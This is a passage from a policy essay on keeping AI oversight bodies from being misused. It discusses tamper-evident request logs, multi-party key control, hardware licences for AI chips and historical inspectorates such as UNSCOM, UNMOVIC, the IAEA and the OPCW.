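3. The system sends the fingerprint to logs run by at least two outside bodies, perhaps a court and the national audit office. It also sends a few harmless details, such as the category of purpose. The logs return signed timestamps.
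4. The company receives the record, the random number and the timestamps. It recomputes the fingerprint and hands over the data only if everything matches. Later it asks for an inclusion proof.
5. A security-cleared auditor can demand the full record behind any entry and check it against the fingerprint. After two years the overseer must publish the record or ask a judge for more time.

Anyone could count the entries in the public logs, so an overseer that had logged 60 requests could not report only 40 without being caught. Companies would check that each demand they received had been logged, as browsers do with certificates, and they would have their own reasons to refuse any that was missing. The law would have to protect companies that refused, since a developer waiting for a licence might not want to annoy the licensing body.

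The overseer should log requests from other agencies when they arrive, before anyone decides on them. The log would then also include refused requests, which the FBI declined to record.

The weak point is data that the overseer already holds. An inspector can open a file in the overseer's own database without going through a company, so the database would have to require a timestamp before each search. Engineers could still build a function that nobody thinks of as a search, like the FBI's filter, and an administrator could copy the whole database. Officials could also share information in conversation, which would leave no entry.

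An official can log a false purpose. If the official writes "safety test" in March, the log proves only that the official wrote it then and didn't change it after a scandal in June. An auditor can then compare that entry with what the agency went on to do with the data.

### Publishing without exposing weaknesses

An overseer can publish records of how it uses its powers without including findings about what a model can do. Officials may still object that publication would help attackers, the concern behind the 2026 halt to the US testing centre's public reports. That concern is a good reason to withhold some findings, but a record that a testing centre gave four sets of results to the NSA in May would help attackers very little, and it would show legislators whom the centre was working for.

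Even totals can reveal which model an overseer is examining, because few companies build the most advanced models. If an overseer logs an urgent biological-weapons test the week after a major release, readers can guess which model prompted it. Publishing totals quarterly and delaying the details would reduce this risk, but the public would also be warned later.

Legal interpretations are usually easier to publish, because a judge can explain what a word means without describing an operation. ODNI (2025) released a redacted ruling in which the surveillance court refused to approve a proposed technique because it did not meet the statute's requirements.

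Sometimes the legal interpretation is itself what officials want to keep secret. Defenders of the phone-records programme plausibly argued that terrorists would change their habits if they knew how much the government collected. But when the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined the programme in 2014, it found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. Officials had been able to overstate the secret programme's value for seven years because so few people were allowed to check. An AI law should therefore let a judge, not the overseer, decide what stays unpublished, and require the overseer to justify the secrecy again at fixed intervals.

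## Control shared among several parties

Shared control is meant to prevent misuse, whereas a duty to publish exposes it only afterward. It makes an action impossible until several people who answer to different authorities have approved it. For example, an AI overseer might need a judge and an auditor to agree before it could give another agency access to its register of compute.

The general form is k-of-n control, which requires approval from a quorum of any k out of n keyholders. The two-person rule for launching nuclear missiles is 2-of-2 control.

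### How cryptography enforces a quorum

When a rule requires three officials to sign a form, a clerk can still act on only two signatures, but cryptography can remove that option.

One method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979. Suppose the key to an encrypted database is the number 7, and any three of five keyholders should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 2x + x², and gives each keyholder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) or (5, 42). Only one curve of this type passes through any three points, so three keyholders can work out where it crosses the axis. For the first three, the sum is 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two keyholders learn nothing, because for every possible key there is a curve that fits both of their points. (Real systems use very large numbers and a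 form of clock arithmetic, which makes this exactly true.)

But the three keyholders have to combine their points on some computer, and whoever runs it then has the whole key and can keep a copy. Threshold signatures avoid this. Each keyholder uses a share to make part of a signature, and software combines the parts into one ordinary signature without assembling the key.

A simpler option is to give each keyholder a complete key and program the device to count valid signatures. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026), a design for controlling what software robots install, does this because threshold schemes require the signers to interact. Checking packages with three signatures took 2.46 times as long as with one, which would hardly matter for a decision made every few months. A public body should probably prefer separate signatures because they show who approved,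 which a combined signature usually does not.

### The arithmetic of capture and refusal

Suppose that each of five keyholders has a 0.1 probability of being captured, whether by bribery, threats, hacking or replacement with a loyalist. If three must approve and the captures are independent, the probability that captured keyholders can act is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0086.

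A single keyholder would be captured with probability 0.1, so sharing control has cut the risk by a factor of almost twelve.

Now suppose that three of the five answer to one government, which turns bad with probability 0.1. It can order all three to approve, so the risk is at least 0.1 and the other two keyholders add no protection. This is a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats several safeguards or keyholders at once. A technical event, such as a flaw in software that all the keyholders use, would do the same.

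Shared control can also fail by blocking actions that should go ahead. If three of five keyholders must approve an action, three refusals block it. In general, if k of n keyholders must approve, n − k + 1 refusals block the action. The table assumes that each keyholder is independently captured with probability 0.1 and, in a separate calculation, that each refuses or is unavailable with probability 0.1.

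| Approvals needed, out of five | Captured keyholders can act | Refusals block everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

The right number of approvals therefore depends on the action. An AI oversight body could require four to hand its register to the police, because a wrongful disclosure cannot be undone, but only one to warn hospitals about a dangerous fault in a model.

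### The internet's root key

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Since 2010, a single root key has stood at the top of the system of signatures that lets computers check those addresses. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, uses the key about four times a year at a ceremony in California or Virginia.

The key sits inside tamper-resistant devices in a safe at each of two sites. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, from different countries, who each hold the key to a deposit box containing a smartcard. At least three of the seven must take part in each ceremony. ICANN streams the ceremonies and publishes the scripts. Seven other people hold the means to restore a backup if both sites are lost, and five of them would have to take part.

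There is no known case of anyone misusing the root key. The recorded problems have involved difficulty using it as planned. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed the ceremony for several days while a locksmith drilled through the lock. That April the pandemic kept the volunteers at home. Some sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video, and the staff produced nine months' worth of signatures instead of the usual three so that nobody would have to travel again soon.

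That decision was sensible and made in public, but for one day the staff had everything they needed to act without the volunteers who were supposed to check them. Both sites are also under American jurisdiction, so American officials could in principle seize them or order the staff to cooperate, and the volunteers' many nationalities would do little to prevent it.

The ceremonies are good evidence that strangers can run a quorum reliably for years, but weaker evidence that a quorum can withstand a determined government, since forging the root signature would be a conspicuous way to attack anyone. A key that opened every AI developer's confidential files would be a much more tempting target.

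### British surveillance warrants

In Britain a minister and a judge must both approve the most intrusive surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister issues a warrant and a judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office, reviews whether it is necessary and proportionate. The warrant normally has no effect until the commissioner approves it. In urgent cases the minister can issue a warrant that takes effect without prior approval, but the commissioner must decide whether to approve it within three working days.

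The commissioners' annual reports show thousands of applications a year, with well under 1% refused. This could mean that the commissioners approve applications with little scrutiny, or that they are strict and officials have learned to send only applications that would pass.

American experience suggests that refusals are a poor measure of a judge's influence. In 2013 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused none of the government's 1,588 applications for electronic surveillance, and the official count showed changes to only 34. But the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, reported that over three months of that year about 24% of the matters before it had changed substantially after the court asked questions. The official count covered only final applications, so it missed those the government had rewritten or withdrawn earlier. An AI overseer that shared control with a judge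 should publish changes and withdrawals as well as refusals.

A more serious problem with the British arrangement was that the minister and the judge, though independent of each other, both relied on MI5, the domestic security service, for the facts. In 2019 MI5 told the judicial commissioners that it had not properly controlled the copying and deletion of some intercepted data. The commissioners had been approving warrants on the understanding that it had. In January 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had broken the law for years and that the Home Office had failed to make adequate inquiries.

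Emergency regulations made during the pandemic in 2020 also loosened this control. They gave commissioners up to twelve working days, instead of three, to review an urgent warrant, so a minister's decision could remain in force for longer without a commissioner's approval.

### Europol and bank-transfer data

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained records of international bank transfers from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. The arrangement became public in 2006. A 2010 agreement between the EU and the United States allowed SWIFT to keep sending data from Europe on condition that Europol, the EU's police agency, checked each request. The Treasury had to show why it needed the data and keep the request as narrow as possible. SWIFT had to comply once Europol approved.

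Europol's data protection supervisor, the Joint Supervisory Body, inspected the arrangement that November. Europol had received four requests and approved them all. The requests were almost identical and too general for anyone to judge whether they met the agreement's conditions. Treasury officials had given some Europol staff further explanations orally, on condition that nobody took notes, so the supervisor could not tell what Europol had relied on when it approved the requests.

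Although Europol was legally separate from the Treasury, it also had a reason to approve the Treasury's requests. The agreement let Europol ask the Treasury to search the data, and European police received leads from the results, so it wanted the programme to succeed.

Later inspections found that the requests had become more detailed, so the supervisor's criticism had some effect. A second keyholder for an AI overseer would need staff who could understand written evidence and the right to see it. It should also not benefit from the actions it approves, which would rule out an intelligence agency as a check on access to unreleased models.

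### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but let the authorities decode them when they had legal permission. The government would split each chip's key into two parts and store each with a different keyholder. Neither part would reveal anything about the key on its own, so nobody could decode a call without both parts.

The government chose NIST and a division of the Treasury to hold the keys. Both belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, which would be requesting the keys. A president who wanted a key improperly could have ordered both agencies to release it. Under the procedures of February 1994, a violation also gave the person overheard no right to have the evidence excluded from court.

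Splitting the key between two agencies protected against a corrupt clerk or a burglar at one of them, but gave almost no protection against whoever controlled both. After *Slaughter*, moving one part of the key to a regulatory commission would probably not help, because the president could dismiss the commissioners. An American design meant to be independent of the president would need a keyholder in the courts, in Congress or outside the government.

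Clipper also had a technical flaw that let users bypass the keyholders. Each call carried a block of data that the authorities needed to find the key, and the chip checked this block with a 16-bit code. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that a user could try random blocks until one passed the check, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The user then had strong encryption that the authorities could not open even with both parts of the key. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

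### AI chips that obey a quorum of states

The most ambitious proposal for shared control in AI would put the quorum inside the chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor, called the guarantee processor, which would have access to the data and instructions going in and out.

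The guarantee processor could prove facts about the chip's work without revealing the work itself. It could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a training run at a set compute limit. The rule-setter, who can change those rules, could be anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states".

#### Signing an update

Today's AI chips generally accept firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, only if the manufacturer has signed it. This is 1-of-1 control. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes requiring a set number of signatures instead.

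1. The states draft new rules in the form of a firmware update.
2. Each state that approves signs the update's fingerprint with its own private key.
3. The data centre's operator loads the update and the signatures. The chip needs no internet connection.
4. The guarantee processor computes the fingerprint itself and checks each signature against its list of authorised signers. It ignores strangers and counts nobody twice.
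5. Once it has k valid signatures, it accepts the update.

The number of signatures required could vary with the type of change. Rewriting the whole system might require a supermajority, while adjusting a compute limit within a fixed range might require fewer signatures.

An update could also change who may sign the next one. This would let states join later or replace a stolen key. But under a plain 3-of-5 rule, three states could use one update to remove the other two from the list of signers and reduce the number of signatures needed to one. Changes to the list should require every signer's approval, even if changes to ordinary rules do not.

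#### Why permission has to expire

A signed update has no effect if the chip's owner doesn't install it. The owner can also block a command to stop, because the owner controls what data reaches the chip. The design therefore makes the chip stop unless a new permission arrives.

In one version, the chip needs a new signed licence every few months, and each licence specifies the oldest firmware the chip may use. The guarantee processor tracks time with a secure clock and blocks the chip if the licence expires or the firmware is too old. In another version, the firmware itself expires, perhaps after three months.

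Short licences bring new rules into force quickly but mean more work for operators. With a three-month licence, a data centre could ignore an urgent rule for up to three months.

#### The holdout

When updates expire, anyone who can withhold a signature from the next one has great power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) starts from a basic arrangement in which a small group of major states must all sign each update. If they could not agree on the next update, every chip in the system would lock down when the current one expired.

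One state could threaten not to sign in order to extract concessions from the rest. The danger is greatest if that state has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could then refuse to sign and keep its chips running while everyone else's stopped.

Requiring fewer signatures would weaken the holdout but create a different problem. A majority could write rules that slow down a chip or a model used mainly by one rival. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. (They put the number of votes needed to block a change at n − k, but it is one more than that. With five votes and three needed, two refusals still leave a quorum.)

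Their main remedy is to make it easier to keep the old rules than to adopt new ones. Every state would have to sign a new rule, but a smaller number could extend the current rules. They also discuss several additions, each with a weakness.

| Remedy | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Any one state can extend the current rules | A holdout cannot shut down the chips | A state agrees to stricter rules, then secretly extends the looser ones for its own data centres |
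| A majority must extend them | One state cannot secretly keep the old rules alive | If there are three states, two can threaten the third with a lock-down |
| Chips report which rules they are running and cannot go back to older ones | Others can spot a chip on outdated rules | A state claims that the missing chips were lost in transit |
| Special hardware holds each state's signing key and numbers every signature | A state cannot approve two conflicting sets of rules | Nobody has worked out the details |
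| Expired chips fall back to a permanent set of baseline rules | Small or pre-approved work can continue | Nobody can force owners to install a repair if the baseline has a flaw |

Extension by majority looks like the best starting point. If five states share control and any three can extend existing arrangements, a lone holdout can delay new rules but cannot make those arrangements lapse. The drawback is that a dangerous gap in the old rules stays open as long as one state refuses to close it. Aarne and Petrie also raise the possibility of accepting the veto, so that advanced AI research could continue only while every major state consented. That would suit people who think a halt is safer than a mistake, but any one of those governments could then halt the research for unrelated reasons.

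#### The power of whoever sets the rules

Petrie and colleagues warn that whoever sets the rules can "very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices", and acknowledge that a worldwide system of this kind would have significant potential for abuse. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents through signed compute licences, similarly calls the signing key "the locus of governance authority".

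Unlike a general rule, a licence can apply to a single chip, so a government that issues licences can let one company's expire while renewing everyone else's. Withholding a renewal would have much of the effect of the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, without needing any customer's cooperation.

How much power the licence gives each state depends on how many signatures it needs. Petrie and colleagues mention both extremes, requiring every state's signature and requiring only one. Suppose there are five states, each with an independent 0.1 probability of refusing for improper reasons. If a licence needs all five signatures, any one state can switch off a chip by refusing, and the probability that at least one will is 0.41. If any one signature is enough, all five must refuse to switch it off, which has a probability of 0.00001. The second arrangement protects owners very well, but it also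 lets one careless or friendly government keep a dangerous developer running.

A flaw in the chips could defeat all the signers at once. Every guarantee processor would run the same check, so one way around it might work on millions of chips, much as Blaze's trick got around both of Clipper's keyholders. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a processor to the same specification. The chip would lock down whenever the two processors' outputs differed, so a back door in one would be useless without a matching fault in the other. But an error in the shared specification would affect both.

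They also calculate when a state would gain by breaking out. Let the value of keeping the agreement be 1 and the value of winning an AI race be U. If the race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the first to break out wins with probability w, a state gains by breaking out when U × (1 − d) × w is greater than 1. With U at 1.5 and d at 0.1, w would have to exceed about 0.74.

Enforced rules can make this worse. A state that has found a way around them escapes the limits immediately while its rivals' chips remain restricted, so its chance of winning rises. If the chips only report how they were used, the rivals can respond as soon as they detect a violation. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable. It would also give governments no new means of switching off anyone's chips, which is a good reason to try it first. The exact threshold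 is not very reliable, since it depends on guesses about how much governments want to win and how much they fear disaster.

#### What exists in late 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in April and rated control of training runs by several parties as speculative, the lowest of four grades. No prototype existed, and basic questions remained open, including who would choose the signatories and what should happen when one does not respond.

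Off-switches are somewhat closer to practical use. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip with thousands of separate security blocks, each of which would need regular authorisation. Ansari classes this as technically plausible but still in need of research. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found that four of eight proposals for international AI agreements already rely on kill switches, and three on licences built into firmware.

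Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large data centres by 2027. But they estimated that if the functions had to be built into the chips, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer started work until the new chips displaced the old ones at the frontier. Even if a manufacturer had started when their report appeared in April 2025, the changeover would be unlikely to finish before 2029.

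Some components have advanced for commercial reasons. In 2025, the encryption that protects data while an AI chip processes it did not yet cover several chips at once. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, extends it to 72 chips, according to VentureBeat. A start-up called TamperSec is developing enclosures that detect tampering, according to a hiring notice posted by jonathan h.

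Checks on chip location have advanced the furthest. On 1 December, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of its products for audits by the US Commerce Department. Congress may go further by passing the proposed Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The industry's trade association called such requirements potentially infeasible, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia staff told him they could meet them.

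These measures address a real smuggling problem, and a location check is much less intrusive than an off-switch. But one company runs the tool and one government audits the results, with no quorum. If off-switches are introduced in the same way, a single signer will probably control them at first. Adding other signers later would require an update, which the chips would accept only with the existing signer's approval. A legislature that wants shared control would therefore have to require it before the chips leave the factory.

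## International inspectorates and the states that supply them

An international inspectorate answers to many governments, so no single president can dismiss its head or give it new orders. But it depends on governments for experts, instruments and intelligence, which gives them another way to influence it. The governments best able to supply these often have the most to gain from what inspectors see. A government that could never win a vote to use inspections for spying could still try to spy through a technician it lends.

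Member states may also want the inspectorate's files. Russia is a member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. Their car held equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network.

### American eavesdropping through UNSCOM

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had no approved budget. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, published by its successor, UNMOVIC, records that governments lent and paid almost all of UNSCOM's headquarters staff and inspectors, and supplied much of its equipment.

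In *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, Gellman (1999) described how the United States exploited this dependence. UNSCOM watched more than 300 Iraqi sites with video cameras, and at first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996 UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations that American technicians built and maintained. According to Gellman's sources, the technicians were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the stations to pick up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders. Most of this traffic had nothing to do with forbidden weapons.

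The CIA reportedly told UNSCOM's American deputy head about the antennas, but not the two men who led UNSCOM in those years, Rolf Ekeus of Sweden and Richard Butler of Australia. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge of the relays, and Washington eventually recalled the colonel.

UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate operation, code-named Shake the Tree, which used scanners to pick up the radio messages Iraqi officials sent while hiding weapons. Many of those officials also belonged to Saddam Hussein's inner circle, so the recordings could help anyone trying to undermine the regime. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials called this extra intelligence a by-product of the inspections. To prevent this second use, UNSCOM would have had to control who received the recordings. Limiting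 what the scanners could record would not have worked, because the same conversations were useful for both purposes.

The US government confirmed Shake the Tree in January 1999. The account of the hidden antennas relies on unnamed officials and on documents about the operation. Ekeus doubted this account because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have found anything unusual. But spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat earlier flat denials that Washington had placed agents on UNSCOM's teams without UNSCOM's knowledge. The account is probably true, though nobody has proved it publicly.

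### What the disclosures cost

Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying for years. In August 1998 Scott Ritter, an American who had led some of its inspections, resigned, and the publicity drew attention to UNSCOM's links with American and Israeli intelligence. In December UNSCOM left Iraq just before American and British airstrikes, and Iraq refused to let it return. On 6 January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported the eavesdropping. *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999) cited confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, who said Annan had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped American efforts against the regime. The report about the relay stations followed in March.

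The disclosures made UNSCOM very hard to revive, though they did not end the inspections. Arms Control Today, a specialist journal, wrote that UNSCOM's credibility "may have been fatally undermined". Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that Russia called for its abolition. The Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC in December 1999, but Iraq admitted no inspectors until November 2002. According to UNMOVIC's history, monitoring had halted Iraq's forbidden missile projects, and Iraq resumed such work only while inspectors were absent. Spying was only one cause of that absence, since Iraq had obstructed inspectors from the start and wanted sanctions to end.

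Gellman's sources said that American officials had considered the risk that the operation would discredit arms control, but judged discovery unlikely. Only the United States received the intercepts, but exposing the operation would harm every country that relied on the inspections. A member state in that position will accept risks that the inspectorate would refuse.

The officials were also wrong about the risk of discovery. Some of UNSCOM's technical staff noticed unexplained bursts of radio traffic but could not identify the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad guessed that Americans were running an interception operation from the UN's offices, and British intelligence intercepted the agent's message and asked the Americans to explain. By May 1997 the Iranian and British governments were suspicious, while UNSCOM's leaders still knew nothing about the operation.

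### What UNMOVIC changed

The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced UNSCOM. Its first head, Hans Blix, had run the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview with Arms Control Today, Blix promised that intelligence would flow only from governments to inspectors, and said of any inspector who also worked for another agency, "I will throw them out".

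| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Governments lent and paid them | The UN employed them, with a reserve list from more than 50 countries | Governments still lent a few specialists, including communications staff |
| Equipment | Governments lent much of it | UNMOVIC bought most of it | It still borrowed some rare items, such as ground-penetrating radar |
| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, then 0.8% of Iraq's oil sales from 1996 | The same share of oil sales | The income depended on a programme that the Security Council had to keep renewing |
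| Intelligence | Several groups received it, Blix believed | One specialist received it, and the supplier decided who else could see it | Inspectors had to tell agencies what they were looking for |

The steady oil income began under UNSCOM in the same year as the relay stations, so money alone would not have kept the spies out. The employment rule makes an exception for communications staff, which is awkward because the reported spying had depended on borrowed communications technicians.

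Some experts thought one-way intelligence was too restrictive. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, argued that inspectors need to share key findings with governments and hear their analysts' interpretations. It credited such exchanges, under controlled procedures, with many of the best results of the 1990s. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar part may well need a foreign agency to identify it. But the agency learns something about the site from every such question, so the one-way rule gives up some accuracy in return for trust.

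UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months before the 2003 invasion, and no one has shown that a member state used it for spying in that time. It reported finding no evidence of renewed weapons programmes while the United States, the UN's most powerful member, was arguing for war, and the American search after the invasion found no stockpiles. This is good evidence that UNMOVIC's conclusions were independent.

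It is weaker evidence that the safeguards kept spies out, because the relay operation had lasted for years without UNSCOM's leaders noticing. Blix later said he suspected that someone had bugged his home and office in New York. Iraq's accusations also continued under the new rules, and in January 2003 Saddam Hussein accused UNMOVIC's inspectors of doing intelligence work.

### Confidentiality at the IAEA

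The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its standard safeguards agreement forbids it to pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person. It may give specific information to its 35-country governing board and to staff who need it for safeguards work, but only as much as that work requires. A country can also refuse particular inspectors. Iran withdrew its acceptance of several European inspectors after their governments backed a resolution against it.

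The reports an inspectorate sends its members are the weak point, because even if the inspectors follow every rule, a country's information may reach its enemies through a government entitled to read the reports. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA sent its members a confidential report on Iran, and the press had it the same day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

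#### Accusations on both sides

According to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025), the IAEA told members in a report of 31 May 2025 that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's confidential documents some years earlier. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* adds that the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask. Iran could have used them to prepare its answers in advance.

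Iran then accused the IAEA of working for Israel. On 12 June Iranian media published documents that supposedly proved Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had followed Israeli instructions. Fair Observer summarises a more serious allegation that Grossi had given Israeli intelligence the names of Iranian scientists and details of research sites.

The published papers don't support this. According to Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025), one was a request for a meeting in May 2016, more than three years before Grossi took charge of the IAEA. The Jerusalem Post found only public records, routine letters and an Israeli diplomat's personal emails. It is an Israeli newspaper, but Iran had a strong reason to publish a list of leaked names if it had one.

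Iran had firmer grounds for complaining about the IAEA's sources. In the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran objected that the May report relied on material from Israel, which it accused of sabotage and of killing Iranian nuclear scientists. The IAEA said it had checked the Israeli material independently. Using an enemy's intelligence differs from leaking to that enemy, and inspectors who refused it would miss real violations. But a government under inspection can hardly tell whether the inspectors are also passing information back.

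| Claim | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| The United States benefited from eavesdropping that UNSCOM knew about | American officials confirmed it | Established, though they disputed the purpose |
| The United States hid antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations | Unnamed officials and documents; Ekeus was sceptical | Probable |
| Iran obtained confidential IAEA documents | The IAEA called its evidence conclusive | Likely, but outsiders cannot check the evidence |
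| The IAEA's head gave scientists' names to Israel | Iran's word; the published papers do not show it | Unsupported |

#### Inspections in late 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. By February 2026 inspectors had visited nearly all the undamaged sites at least once, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of that month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter.

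The IAEA last recorded that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not been able to verify it for almost a year and a half. They also do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the bombing began.

Iran says that normal inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens further attacks. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran also raised concerns about confidentiality in a letter about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and say that no technical obstacle prevents inspections from resuming.

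Distrust can keep inspectors out as effectively as proven spying. It is also easier to fake, and a government with something to hide has good reason to complain of leaks. In Iran's case, the bombing probably matters more than confidentiality, so better secrecy rules would not be enough to reopen the sites. Such rules could still make false accusations easier to answer, for instance by letting an auditor trusted by both sides check a log of everyone who had opened a file.

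### The OPCW's power to name attackers

Members can also give an inspectorate a new task openly, by voting for it. For years the OPCW's inspectors in Syria could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them. From 2016 a joint OPCW-UN body named those responsible, until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in November 2017. Britain and its allies called a special session of all OPCW members in 2018, after a nerve-agent attack in the English city of Salisbury and a chlorine attack in the Syrian city of Douma. On 27 June they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. In 2020 its new investigation team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017.

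Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that a new function required an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a single member's vote can block. Supporters replied that the Convention lets a two-thirds majority of members present and voting decide how to secure compliance. The main disagreement was whether naming a violator is part of checking compliance or a separate job. The supporters' reading seems better, since a ban on using a weapon is hard to enforce if inspectors may never say who used it. But the 82 votes came from fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members, and the decision let the OPCW do work that a veto had stopped in the Security Council.

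Members voted for this growth openly and all at once, so it differs from ordinary mission creep. A voted expansion has a good claim to legitimacy if the founding treaty provides for the vote, the new task has clear limits, and outvoted members can contest the results. The OPCW's decision met these conditions fairly well, and its team could investigate and report but not punish.

A vote could also change how an AI inspectorate uses data that members have already handed over. If countries declare their data centres for safety checks and a majority later votes to use the declarations to enforce export controls, the outvoted countries cannot take the information back. The treaty could let the inspectorate use only data it collects after such a vote for new tasks, unless the country that supplied the earlier data agrees otherwise. It would need an exception for evidence that someone had broken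 the original rules.

### Staff, instruments and data in an AI inspectorate

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check that countries follow rules on large-scale AI: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure power use and the like, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The researchers warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, and that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

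An AI inspectorate should employ its own inspectors, as UNMOVIC did, but it would struggle to find them. UNMOVIC had trouble recruiting people with practical experience of biological weapons because only a few countries had such people. Expertise in the most advanced AI chips is also concentrated in a few countries, and companies pay very well for it. The inspectorate would probably have to borrow some specialists at first. It could keep them away from communications equipment and pair each one with a colleague from a rival country.

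Like UNSCOM's relay stations, a network tap would sit inside a sensitive site and carry data for a legitimate purpose, and few people could tell whether it did anything else. Baker and colleagues propose devices that all sides have vetted. If the account of the hidden antennas is right, Iraqi technicians opened the relay stations without finding the antennas, so vetting would take more than a quick look inside. The inspectorate could buy many identical devices and let each country choose some at random to dismantle in its own laboratory.

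Where the data is stored also matters. UNSCOM's tapes stayed at the sites until inspectors collected them, which was slow but needed no relay stations. However, an inspected country that holds the data can withhold it. In 2021 Iran agreed to keep the recordings from some IAEA cameras and hand them over if the nuclear deal was revived, which never happened. A sealed store at the data centre that opens only with keys from both the host and the inspectorate would make copying harder, but the host could still refuse to use its key. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

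Member states would normally need to receive only a conclusion, such as whether a training run stayed under its compute limit. Some instruments can be built to show only that conclusion, an approach inspectors have tried with warheads. When a government disputes a finding, its experts could examine the evidence at the site without taking a copy. National intelligence agencies could still send tips, and the inspectorate could log every question it asked them so that an auditor could later check what the questions had revealed to the agencies.

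## Keeping little data and deleting it

Boards, publication duties and keyholders are meant to control who uses an overseer's data, but the data is still there if these controls fail. Data minimisation means collecting and keeping no more data than the task needs. Nobody can search data that was never collected or has been deleted, however much power they later gain.

Whoever later controls the institution can still order it to start collecting data. But new collection takes time, people tend to notice it, and it reveals little about the past. An official who wants to know which journalists rented computing power last year can't find out by changing the rules this year, unless somebody kept the records.

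An overseer can hold less data in five ways.

| Method | Example | What a new controller inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Not collecting | An inspector looks at a customer's passport and hands it back | Nothing |
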